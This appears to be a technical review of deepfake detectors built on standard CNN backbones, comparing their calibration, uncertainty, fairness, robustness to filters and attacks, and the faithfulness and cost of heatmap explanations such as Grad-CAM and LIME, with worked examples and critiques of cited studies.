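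Fraunhofer SIT's detector for live calls scores every face on screen and can show a heatmap of the regions behind the decision, according to the institute's *Deepfake-Detektor enttarnt Betrüger in Echtzeit* (2026). It works better with good light and a good connection. The institute doesn't disclose the network's architecture beyond calling it "a classification model". The system, which also checks voices, runs on a laptop with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. That is about 100 times what a ResNet-50 needs for one face, so the system may use much larger networks, but much of that memory could also be spare.

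In October 2026 the system was still a demonstrator. Fraunhofer intends its warning to prompt the user to ask the caller specific questions or call back through another channel, not to settle whether the caller is real. These checks limit the harm from false alarms.

In the bachelor's thesis *Real-time Deepfake Detection in Online Video Conferencing*, Malega (2026) argues that live detection doesn't need special hardware. The thesis describes a browser extension for ordinary computers that combines a convolutional backbone with a model of how the face changes over time. The extension reached an AUC of 0.9935 and 98.3% accuracy on a set of video-conference deepfakes. Malega also trained it on conference-style fakes, so the results don't show how well it would detect fakes made with an unfamiliar face-swapping program.

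Commercial products are appearing too. Biometric Update's *new deepfake detection product launches reflect expanding market* (2026) describes Halo, a program from Scam.ai that checks video calls locally on PCs with Qualcomm chips. *Deepfake scams are getting uglier, and Bitdefender now has an app* (Vargas, 2026) describes RealCheck, the security company's Android and iOS app, which checks suspicious videos for signs of both manipulation and a scam. Neither report identifies the architecture, so these products don't show that a particular CNN runs well on a phone or PC.

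Microsoft planned to let outside companies' detectors show warnings in Teams meetings from November 2026, according to *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (Abdullahi, 2026). False alarms would be an especially serious problem in ordinary meetings, because nearly every face the detector checked would be real.

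## How reliable are their scores on altered and unfamiliar fakes?

A detector's scores become unreliable when the fakes differ from those it was trained on, whether its backbone is large or small. In one test, Xception's probabilities were off by an average of 7 percentage points for one face-swapping method and 58 for one image generator. Beauty filters also make fakes harder to detect. Xception and EfficientNet-B4 each missed about 57% of filtered fakes on average.

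### Calibration and how to measure it

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match the facts, so that about 90% of the faces it scores at 0.9 are fake. AUC can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the images into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its actual share of fakes. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of images:

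ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin / all images) × |share of fakes − average score|

Suppose a detector scores 100 faces:

| Bin | Faces | Average score | Share of fakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middle scores | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| High scores | 30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11, so the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average. A moderator who removed every face in the top bin would expect 10% of the removals to be wrong, but 30% would be. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) uses a common variant of the ECE that compares confidence in an answer with the share of correct answers.

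A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. In the example, 41 of the 100 faces are fake. A program that gave every face a score of 0.41 would have an ECE of zero, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Developers can correct a trained detector's scores with a calibrator, a simple function fitted to labelled examples. One common type, Platt scaling, calculates the probability as 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), where z is the detector's raw score and a and b are the fitted values. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a raw score of 3 gives a probability of 0.82 instead of the uncalibrated 0.95. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0. If a is positive, the AUC doesn't change.

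### Do small networks have less reliable scores?

Studies of general image classifiers disagree about whether larger models are better calibrated on changed images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that larger models were often slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but that their calibration held up better when the images changed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration on changed images tended to get worse with size, and attributed one large model's better results to its pretraining. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), the convolutional network ConvNeXt had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on changed images, which suggests that a network's design can affect calibration even when its size does not.

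For fakes, Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ResNet-18 with the larger EfficientNet-B4. Both learned from 2,800 whole images on political topics, half of them AI-generated. The larger network had the lower ECE in each of these tests:

| Test images | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators | 0.138 | 0.067 |
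| Unfamiliar generators | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| Unfamiliar generators, after temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.055 |

These numbers are doubtful. In a separate comparison of ways to prepare the images, the same networks had ECEs of 0.026 and 0.017 on familiar generators, with what appear to be the same image size and pixel scaling. For ResNet-18, the two results differ by 0.112, more than the gap of 0.071 between the two networks. Gardoș also lists 129 DALL·E images in the test set for one network and 156 for the other, although both should have received the same 600 images.

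Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, made a broader comparison of eleven networks. They trained all of them on FaceForensics++ with largely the same settings and asked whether a network's uncertainty reveals which of its answers are wrong. They combined five signs of uncertainty into one number per image. One sign is how much the result varies when the program randomly switches off parts of the network. Another is how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The table gives the correlation between this number and actual errors for six of the networks, where 0 means that uncertainty says nothing about errors:

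| Network | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.469 | 0.196 | −0.006 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.451 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.452 | 0.149 | 0.026 |
| Xception | 0.414 | 0.151 | −0.023 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.145 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.426 | 0.178 | 0.008 |

EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest of the six networks and has the highest correlation on both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. But the differences between networks are small, and Sharma and colleagues repeated the training only for Xception and the ResNets. Changing the dataset has a much larger effect. On DFDC, uncertainty doesn't usefully predict errors for any of the six networks.

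Of the five signs, only the distance from the training images correlated with errors about as strongly on the other datasets as on FaceForensics++. Averaged over all eleven networks, its correlation was 0.086 on FaceForensics++ and 0.083 on the other datasets, while the other four signs lost more than 90% of their correlation. A correlation of 0.083 is still too weak to identify individual errors.

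### Calibration on unfamiliar generators

How well a detector separates a given generator's fakes from real faces predicts its calibration error much better than the detector's size does. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three published detectors, all trained on face swaps. One uses Xception, another uses EfficientNet-B4, and the third uses a vision transformer from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions.

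The test fakes came from the part of DF40 that uses Celeb-DF footage, and included face swaps, reenactment and wholly generated faces. Biswas calculated each detector's AUC and ECE separately for every generator:

| Detector | Generators | AUC, lowest to highest | Correlation of ECE with AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 21 | 0.43–0.95 | −0.98 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 20 | 0.47–0.94 | −0.98 |
| CLIP transformer | 20 | 0.56–0.99 | −0.95 |

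Across all 61 combinations of detector and generator, the correlation between AUC and ECE was −0.96, where −1 would mean that ECE falls in an exact straight line as AUC rises. The three detectors therefore have similar calibration errors at a given AUC, despite their different designs.

This relationship arises partly because about 83% of the test frames were fake. A detector that misses most fakes gives an average score far below 0.83, and this gap raises its ECE. The gap typically accounted for 78% of the ECE. But when Biswas repeated the calculation with equal numbers of real and fake frames, the correlations were still −0.95, −0.99 and −0.85.

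### What a calibrator can repair

A calibrator works well only on fakes like those used to fit it. Biswas fitted one to Xception's scores on six face-swapping methods, then applied it without changes to all 21 generators. The table compares this fixed calibrator with one fitted to labelled frames from the same generator as the test frames:

| Generator | Type of fake | AUC | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, fixed calibrator | ECE, fitted to this generator |
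|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | Face swap | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| DDIM | Wholly generated | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | Wholly generated | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| Wav2Lip | Mouth movements | 0.470 | 0.511 | 0.432 | 0.018 |
| PixArt | Wholly generated | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

With the fixed calibrator, the average ECE was 0.033 on generators where Xception's AUC was above 0.85, and 0.451 on those where the AUC was below 0.60. Three types of calibrator gave almost the same results, so a more sophisticated calibrator is unlikely to help. Biswas ran this test only on Xception.

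Labelled frames from the new generator largely correct the miscalibration. About 100 of them lowered the median ECE to between 0.03 and 0.05 at every AUC that Biswas tried, even for a detector with an AUC of 0.26. But calibration doesn't make a detector better at finding fakes. Xception can barely tell PixArt faces from real ones, so a calibrator can do little more than give every frame a score near 0.83, the overall share of fakes. That score would be badly wrong on a platform where only 1% of faces are fake, so the labelled frames need about the same share of fakes as the platform.

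A platform may have no labels when a new generator appears. Biswas found that the average entropy of a detector's scores, which is highest when they are close to 0.5, can still reveal that the scores are unreliable. For Xception, it almost perfectly separated the 14 generators on which the fixed calibrator had an ECE above 0.1 from the other seven. But entropy is a better warning for some backbones than for others. Its correlation with AUC was −0.84 for Xception and −0.95 for the CLIP transformer, but only −0.38 for EfficientNet-B4.

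### The training fakes matter more than the backbone

In the comparison of generators, Xception's uncorrected ECE ranged from 0.069 to 0.580. It was lowest on face swaps, the type of fake Xception had trained on. The backbone can't explain this range, because Xception's design and weights stayed the same and only the test fakes changed.

In another experiment, Biswas took a version of Xception trained on reenactment and tested it on fakes from four generators, two of them face-swapping methods. Its AUCs were between 0.26 and 0.46, while the version trained on face swaps had scored between 0.65 and 0.95 on the same images. The reenactment version also had a much higher calibration error. Both versions had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training.

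The choice of detector still matters, because some recognise more unfamiliar fakes than others. On the same 20 generators, EfficientNet-B4 misclassified 47% of frames and the CLIP transformer 25%. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026), the ECEs of recent specialised detectors on Celeb-DF ranged from 0.014 to 0.131. These detectors differ in both design and training method, so the range doesn't show how much the backbone affects ECE.

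### Uncertainty in four standard networks

Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, measured uncertainty by turning each network into a Bayesian version, which stores a range of plausible values for every weight instead of a single number. They ran this version several times, drawing new weights at random each time, and averaged the predictions. Predictive uncertainty is the entropy of that average. It ranges from 0, when the network is certain, to a maximum of 0.69 with two classes or 1.79 with six.

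All four networks had to identify the source of each face in FaceForensics++, which could be real or one of five forgery methods. The results also include ordinary real-or-fake classification for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet:

| Task and network | Accuracy, ordinary version (%) | Accuracy, Bayesian version (%) | Predictive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: ResNet-18 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 0.131 |
| Source: Xception | 99.2 | 89.4 | 0.344 |
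| Source: EfficientNet | 99.5 | 89.8 | 0.894 |
| Source: MobileNet | 99.4 | 91.1 | 1.154 |
| Real or fake: ResNet-18 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 0.037 |
| Real or fake: EfficientNet | 99.4 | 90.9 | 0.263 |

Kose and colleagues conclude that large, complex networks overfit and that smaller ones are more stable. MobileNet contradicts this, since it is very small but had the highest uncertainty of the four. The conversion to a Bayesian version may work less well on depthwise separable convolutions, which every network here except ResNet-18 uses. The paper cited for the EfficientNet detector also combines EfficientNet with a transformer, so this result may not describe EfficientNet alone.

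A network should be uncertain about images it often gets wrong, so high uncertainty doesn't by itself mean poor calibration. But the Bayesian ResNet-18 was not always more uncertain about the unfamiliar fakes it got wrong more often. When Kose and colleagues left one forgery method out of training and tested on it, accuracy was 71% for NeuralTextures and 18% for FaceSwap, yet uncertainty was lower for FaceSwap (0.193 compared with 0.252). A rule that sent uncertain cases to a human would therefore have worked worst on FaceSwap, where the detector made the most errors.

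### Differences between groups of people

An average score can hide large differences in how well a detector works on different people. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) compared Xception with MobileNetV3-Small, which has about a ninth of the parameters. An automatic classifier sorted the faces into 14 groups by gender and ethnicity. The first test used familiar fakes from OpenForensics. For the second, they trained the networks on FaceForensics++ without the fakes made by Face2Face, a reenactment method, and then tested them on those fakes.

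| Test and network | AUC | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | Largest gap in false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: Xception | 0.990 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 5.3 |
| Familiar: MobileNetV3-Small | 0.985 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 5.7 |
| Unfamiliar: Xception | 0.581 | 41.4 | 31.2 | 34.6 |
| Unfamiliar: MobileNetV3-Small | 0.524 | 47.8 | 27.8 | 65.0 |

On familiar fakes, MobileNetV3-Small was only slightly less accurate than Xception and performed almost as evenly across groups. On Face2Face, MobileNetV3-Small had the higher accuracy, while Xception had the higher AUC and the smaller gap between groups, but neither was good enough to use. The gaps between groups are uncertain because the 14 groups share the test portion of a dataset with only 1,000 real videos, which leaves few people in some groups.

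Brown and Russell then added a small calibrator that adjusts the detector's score according to the face's general appearance. It takes the raw score and 512 numbers from a face-recognition network, and needs no gender or ethnicity labels. On familiar fakes, it cut Xception's ECE by 73%. Accuracy rose to 95.6% for Xception and 95.8% for MobileNetV3-Small, moving MobileNetV3-Small ahead. They show the improvement in calibration only for Xception.

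On Face2Face, the calibrator raised Xception's accuracy from 41.4% to 63.9% but raised its AUC only from 0.581 to 0.598. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from moving scores across the 0.5 threshold rather than from separating real and fake faces better.

Apparent differences in calibration between groups can also come from a flaw in the measurement. An earlier version of the study by Biswas found such differences for Xception, but they disappeared after a correction to the way the program filled its bins. The problem arises when a calibrator gives many frames the same score. If the program then fills the bins in file order, and the file lists all real frames before the fakes, most bins contain only one kind. Suppose every frame scores 0.838 and 83% are fake:

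```
correct error                  |0.830 - 0.838|                =  0.008
bins of only real or only fake  0.17 × 0.838 + 0.83 × 0.162   =  0.277
```

Breaking ties at random fixes the flaw. After the correction, Biswas found no clear difference between groups, but the evaluation data included only 70 people, too few to rule out moderate differences. The flaw had also made weak detectors look impossible to calibrate, even with labels from the right generator.

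### Face filters, compression and attacks

Many people smooth their skin or sharpen their features before posting a picture, and the same filters can hide traces of a forgery. In *Realism to Deception*, Saeed, Haq and Malik (2025) applied six treatments to fakes from FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and a third dataset, DeepFakeDetection. Three are simple forms of smoothing. FabSoften smooths blemishes and then restores some skin texture, while GFPGAN uses a generative network to redraw facial detail. The table gives the share of fakes that each detector labelled real, averaged over the three datasets:

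| Treatment | EfficientNet-B4 (%) | Xception (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Smoothing that keeps edges | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Removal of the finest patterns | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| FabSoften | 61.3 | 64.3 |
| GFPGAN | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| FabSoften, then GFPGAN | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Average | 56.6 | 56.6 |

Which network missed fewer fakes depended on the filter and the dataset. EfficientNet-B4 did better in ten of the 18 combinations and Xception in the other eight, and their miss rates never differed by more than 6.7 percentage points. The choice of filter made a much larger difference, with average miss rates ranging from about 43% to 80% across filters.

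Saeed and colleagues don't report what share of unaltered fakes the detectors missed, so these figures don't show how much the filters worsened detection. Xception missed about 35% of FaceForensics++ fakes even with the weakest smoothing they tried, which barely changed the images, so it may have missed many of them without any filter.

JPEG compression did not change the ranking in Gardoș's test. As the quality setting fell from 95 to 10, ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 90.2%, while EfficientNet-B4's dropped only from 98.0% to 97.7%. This is weak evidence that the larger network is more robust, because the study's other results contain inconsistencies.

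Deliberate attacks can do much more damage than filters. Kose and colleagues made small changes to fakes, designed to mislead a ResNet-18 detector. The accuracy of the detector's Bayesian version fell from between 90% and 97% to at most 3%. They report no such test for the other backbones, so their results don't show which backbone resists attacks best.

Training on filtered fakes helps, but mainly against the filter used in training. Saeed and colleagues retrained Xception on FaceForensics++ fakes with one treatment at a time and measured its AUC on three:

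| Training fakes | Tested on edge-keeping smoothing | Tested on FabSoften | Tested on FabSoften and GFPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Edge-keeping smoothing | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| FabSoften | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| FabSoften and GFPGAN | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

An AUC of 0.21 is far below chance: the detector usually scored the filtered fakes as more likely to be real than the real faces. Training on the strongest treatment generalised best to the others. But if only the fakes were filtered, the retrained network may have learned to recognise the filter instead of the forgery. It could then flag retouched photos of real people as fake, so training and test data should include filtered real faces too.

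## Can their decisions be explained?

Several methods can produce a heatmap of the face regions that influenced a detector's score, but the heatmap may not match what the detector used. Grad-CAM, the fastest common method, adds at most a few tens of milliseconds per face to a fast detector, while LIME, SHAP and RISE can add seconds or minutes. In one test on deepfakes, Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched what the detector used when it recognised the fakes well, but not when it could barely tell them from real faces. The available studies don't rank ResNet, Inception, Xception, MobileNet and EfficientNet by explainability.

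### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the network's last feature maps, in which each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. It weights each channel by its effect on the "fake" score:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature maps, A, and the raw score for "fake", *z*.
2. Work backwards from *z* to find its gradient for every value in these maps, which is how fast *z* would change if that value rose slightly.
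3. Average the gradients of each channel *k* over all N positions to get the channel's weight, α_k.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and colour it.

As formulas, for the position in row *i* and column *j*:

α_k = (1/N) · Σ_ij ∂z/∂A_k,ij

map_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k,ij)

In most of the standard backbones, which end with an average over positions and one weighted sum, the gradient is just the classifier's weight for that channel divided by N. The map therefore divides the score among the positions. Here are two channels on a 2×2 map, with classifier weights of 1 and −0.5:

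```
channel 1     channel 2     weighted sum     after ReLU
  4  0          0  2           4  -1            4  0
  2  0          2  0           1   0            1  0
```

The four weighted sums average to 1. If the classifier adds no constant, this average is the raw score, and the probability of a fake is 0.73. Dividing by N only rescales the map. The top right position lowered the score, but the ReLU removes it from the heatmap. A standard Grad-CAM map for "fake" therefore leaves out the evidence that the face is real.

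### LIME, SHAP and RISE

LIME, SHAP and RISE hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. They need only the network's output.

- LIME divides the image into segments, hides random sets of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the segments still visible. Each segment's coefficient is its importance.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the segment appears, over all the orders in which the segments could appear.
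- RISE covers the image with random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it stayed visible.

Suppose an image has only two regions, and a detector gives these scores:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 0.9 |
| Mouth only | 0.8 |
| Eyes only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Revealing the mouth raises the score by 0.7 when the eyes are hidden and by 0.6 when they are visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The value for the eyes is 0.15. The two values add up to the 0.8 difference between the scores of the full image and the empty one. LIME would give the same two values if it weighted all four images equally, though it normally gives more weight to images that resemble the original. RISE gives the mouth 0.85 and the eyes 0.60, so the eyes look much more important on its map than their Shapley value suggests.

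Fifty segments give 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations, so programs test only a sample. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* used 2,000 altered images each for LIME and SHAP and 4,000 for RISE. The study also tested SOBOL, which blurs the cells of an 8×8 grid by varying amounts and measures how much of the variation in the score comes from each cell. SOBOL's settings imply about 2,100 altered images.

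### What this does to a 20-millisecond detector

A backward pass through the whole network takes roughly one to two times as long as a forward pass. If the forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, Grad-CAM takes roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds in total. Stopping the backward pass at the last feature maps keeps the total close to 20 milliseconds, because the program then goes back only through the small classifier.

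| Method | Passes | One face | 15 faces from a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1 forward | 20 ms | 0.3 s |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 20–60 ms | 0.3–0.9 s |
| LIME or SHAP | 2,000 forward | 40 s | 10 min |
| RISE | 4,000 forward | 80 s | 20 min |

These times assume the detector processes one image at a time, but a large graphics card can process many altered images together. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) reports times for four explanation methods applied to an EfficientNetV2 detector on an RTX 4090. LIME took 4.4 seconds per image, SHAP 2.6, RISE 1.8 and SOBOL 0.4.

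RISE was faster than LIME although it scored twice as many images, probably because it processed them in larger batches. Tsigos and colleagues list 200 "inferences" for LIME and 32 for RISE, which is consistent with 200 batches of 10 images for LIME and 32 batches of up to 128 for RISE.

A live detector that checks three frames per second could therefore show a Grad-CAM map for each frame. The other methods are suited to explaining a few faces that the detector has already flagged.

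### Explaining a compressed network

A compressed network may not support the backward pass. Software for running networks on phones often handles only forward passes. Quantisation also makes gradients become zero at a rounded layer unless the program ignores the rounding, as it does in training with simulated quantisation.

For many detectors, a program can compute the Grad-CAM map without gradients. If the network ends in an average and one weighted sum, the program can get the map by multiplying the last feature maps by the classifier's weights. This requires software that gives access to the feature maps. It doesn't work directly for MobileNetV3 or MesoNet, whose classifiers have a hidden layer.

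Otherwise, a developer can use LIME or a similar method, which takes thousands of forward passes. The developer can also run Grad-CAM on the original network, but the compressed one may reach a different decision, or the same decision for different reasons.

### How much detail a map can show

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the network's last feature map. The table gives that feature map's size at each backbone's native input size. The last column is the A100 time listed by Keras multiplied by 2,000, the number of images that LIME or SHAP needs.

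| Backbone | Input (pixels) | Last map | Width of a cell (pixels) | 2,000 passes, one at a time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 224×224 | 7×7 | 32 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 7×7 | 32 | 9 |
| Inception-v3 | 299×299 | 8×8 | 37 | 14 |
| Xception | 299×299 | 10×10 | 30 | 16 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 380×380 | 12×12 | 32 | 30 |

EfficientNet-B4's finer map comes from its larger input. On a 224-pixel crop, its map also has 7×7 cells. A mouth 60 pixels wide then spans about two cells, too few to show whether the network responded to the teeth or the lips. The heatmap looks more detailed because software interpolates between the 49 values when it enlarges the map.

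After dozens of convolutions, a cell's value can also depend on pixels from much of the crop, so a bright cell over the mouth may partly reflect the cheeks or the background.

Doubling the width and height of ResNet-50's input gives a 14×14 Grad-CAM map but quadruples the computation. Removing the first downsampling step, as Gragnaniello and colleagues did to preserve fine traces, has the same effects. Meso-4 shrinks the image less before its last convolution, so Grad-CAM can produce a 32×32 map from a 256-pixel crop, although a finer map does not necessarily reflect the network's decision more faithfully.

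LIME's maps are about as coarse as Grad-CAM's. If LIME divides a 224-pixel crop into 50 segments, each covers about 1,000 pixels on average, almost the same area as one of ResNet-50's cells. But LIME's segments follow edges in the picture, so they can outline a lip or an eyebrow.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

A simple way to test an explanation is to hide the region it highlights and see whether the detector's score falls. This can mislead for deepfake detectors, because a grey patch on a face looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the patch itself rather than what it hides. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* cites work by Gowrisankar and Thing in which such changes to the image could increase the share of fakes caught.

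The study therefore kept the face visible and added faint noise. The researchers took 1,270 fakes from each of four FaceForensics++ methods and divided each picture into segments. In the three segments that an explanation ranked highest, they adjusted the noise, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, to make an EfficientNetV2 detector classify the picture as real. The better an explanation identifies the important regions, the further the detector's accuracy should fall.

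Without noise, the detector classified 96.5% of the images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after the attack, averaged over the four forgery methods. The last column comes from the follow-up by Tsigos and colleagues, which changed how the explanation methods hide parts of the image.

| Explanation method | Accuracy after attack, 2024 (%) | With the 2025 change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 37.1 | 25.8 |
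| SOBOL | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| SHAP | 49.4 | 32.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 61.7 | not tested |
| RISE | 63.9 | 63.9 |

LIME did best, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did little better than RISE. However, the test favoured LIME because LIME ranked the same segments that the researchers attacked, while they had to average the other methods' heatmaps over those segments. They also didn't attack three random segments for comparison, so the results don't show how much better than chance any method was.

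The ranking changed in another test, in which the researchers explained the detector's decision on the original of each fake and then attacked the same places in the fake. On the forgery method called DeepFakes, LIME went from the best of the five explanation methods to the worst. SOBOL did best on three of the four forgery methods.

In 2025, Tsigos and colleagues tried to avoid unnatural patches. They added faint noise across a copy of the image until the detector classified the copy as real or they reached a limit on attempts. They then replaced segments of the original with the matching segments of the copy, which looks almost the same. The method improved LIME, SHAP and SOBOL but left RISE's average unchanged. It added 16 to 17 seconds per image.

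These gains may be partly circular, because the new method and the test both use the same kind of attack. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the method alters the whole image, while the test alters only the chosen segments. But the method and the test still both favour places where faint noise can fool the detector, which may not be the places it relied on in the unaltered image.

### Faithfulness on fakes the detector can't recognise

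Biswas found that Grad-CAM's faithfulness depends heavily on how well the detector recognises the fakes being tested. Biswas divided each image into an 8×8 grid and compared Grad-CAM's importance value for each patch with the change in the fake probability when only that patch was removed. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the two sets of values, so it is 1 if Grad-CAM ranks the patches in the same order as their effects on the fake probability.

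Across 20 generators, this score rose with the detector's AUC (correlation 0.94). For face swaps made with SimSwap and BlendFace, removing the highlighted patches lowered the fake probability most. For images from PixArt and Wav2Lip, which the detector could barely tell from real faces, Grad-CAM's values had no visible relation to the effects of removing patches. The maps were therefore least faithful on unfamiliar fakes, where a reviewer would most need an explanation.

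A detector that misses most fakes from a generator also gives them low fake probabilities. Removing a patch from one of these fakes then takes away little evidence of forgery, which may explain part of the correlation. Biswas says the result covers both Xception and EfficientNet-B4 but gives no separate correlation for EfficientNet-B4, so the result can't show whether one network's maps are more faithful than the other's.

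*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for product photos, using detectors built on a transformer. One detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photos real, and none of the heatmaps tried on it beat a random map. On a better detector, 12 of 17 types of map beat the random map for edited photos, and eight did for wholly generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either kind of photo, but the method was designed for CNNs, so it may do better on the standard backbones.

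High accuracy doesn't guarantee faithful maps, as a study of EfficientNet-B4 shows. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) compared ordinary central training with federated training, in which several organisations train copies of a network on their own data and share only the weights. A server averages these weights after each round. The researchers simulated five organisations with FaceForensics++ and varied how similar the organisations' data were.

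For each test image, they covered the top 10% of pixels on the Grad-CAM map, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. If *f*₀ is the original fake probability and *f_k* the probability after step *k*, the measure of faithfulness is the average drop:

AOPC = (1/10) · Σ (*f*₀ − *f_k*), for *k* = 1 to 10

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AOPC | Overlap with the central map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3 | 0.069 | |
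| Federated, very similar data | 96.7 | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, fairly similar data | 95.3 | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| Federated, less similar data | 94.4 | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, very different data | 78.4 | −0.010 | 0.13 |

The centrally trained network was the most accurate, but two federated networks had higher AOPCs. Shahid and Mehboob suggest that averaging several networks suppresses quirks that a single training run might introduce, though they didn't test this.

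The overlap column gives the area shared by the most highlighted fifth of each map and the most highlighted fifth of the central network's map, divided by their combined area. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11, so the network trained on very different data is close to chance. The other three share about 70% of their highlighted area with the central network.

Shahid and Mehboob call the worst network's explanations misleading because its AOPC is negative. But a value of −0.010 more likely means that covering the highlighted pixels made almost no difference. The network may also have been useless at detecting fakes, since labelling every image fake would have given 83% accuracy if the test set had the dataset's five-to-one ratio of fake to real videos.

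The smaller differences are also uncertain. The AOPC average includes real faces, whose fake probability starts near zero and can hardly fall. Shahid and Mehboob report no comparison with random maps, which would also lower the score as they covered more of the face.

They did check whether the maps depend on what the network learned, by replacing its weights with random ones. The overlap between the old and new maps was below 0.3, the limit they had set in advance, so the maps passed. Maps must pass this check to explain the network, but passing doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to it.

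### Why a heatmap on the eyes or mouth proves little

Researchers often treat a heatmap that highlights the eyes or mouth as a sign that a detector works properly. In *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, Kirui, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM and LIME to a detector that combines Xception with a frequency branch. They present the detector's focus on the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face as consistent evidence of manipulation.

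A focus on the eyes and mouth has simpler explanations. They are the most detailed parts of any face, real or fake, and in an aligned crop they always sit near the middle. In Kuturin and colleagues' product photos, a fixed blob in the centre, which didn't depend on the detector, located edited areas about as well as their best heatmap.

Overlap with the altered region is also weak evidence. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (Aribe, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM and forensic heatmaps overlapped with the manipulated region in 82% of cases. How much this figure means depends on how much overlap was required and how large the region was. If a forgery covers 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 map, ten randomly chosen cells will include at least one altered cell more than 99.9% of the time.

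Two detectors can also produce different maps for the same picture. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) compares MobileNetV2 with a small CNN on real and generated faces. For one image, MobileNetV2's map covered much of the upper face, while the small CNN's was concentrated near the eyes. Both maps look plausible, but Korchi and Waga warn that neither shows what caused the decision.

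Heatmaps can still help developers find shortcuts, which are features that separate real from fake in the training data but have nothing to do with forgery. If a map highlights a broadcaster's logo or a black border, the detector has probably learned a shortcut. A developer can check by covering the logo, or by adding it to real videos, and measuring how the score changes. A map that highlights the mouth is less informative, because good and bad detectors can both produce one.

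Heatmaps can't reveal every shortcut, however. In Kuturin and colleagues' original data, the real photos were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Their detector's score on a measure similar to AUC fell from 0.9999 out of 1 to 0.7254 after they converted the generated photos to WebP, which exposed its reliance on file format. The traces of a file format cover the whole picture, so no single highlighted region would have revealed the problem.

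### Detectors with built-in explanations

Some detectors produce an explanation as part of the decision. A patch classifier scores many small areas of the face and averages the scores. If four patches score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 classifies the face as real, but a reviewer can still see that one patch looked fake. The map of patch scores needs no extra computation and shows exactly how the detector reached the final score. Each patch score also depends on a limited area of the image, unlike a cell in ResNet-50's last feature map.

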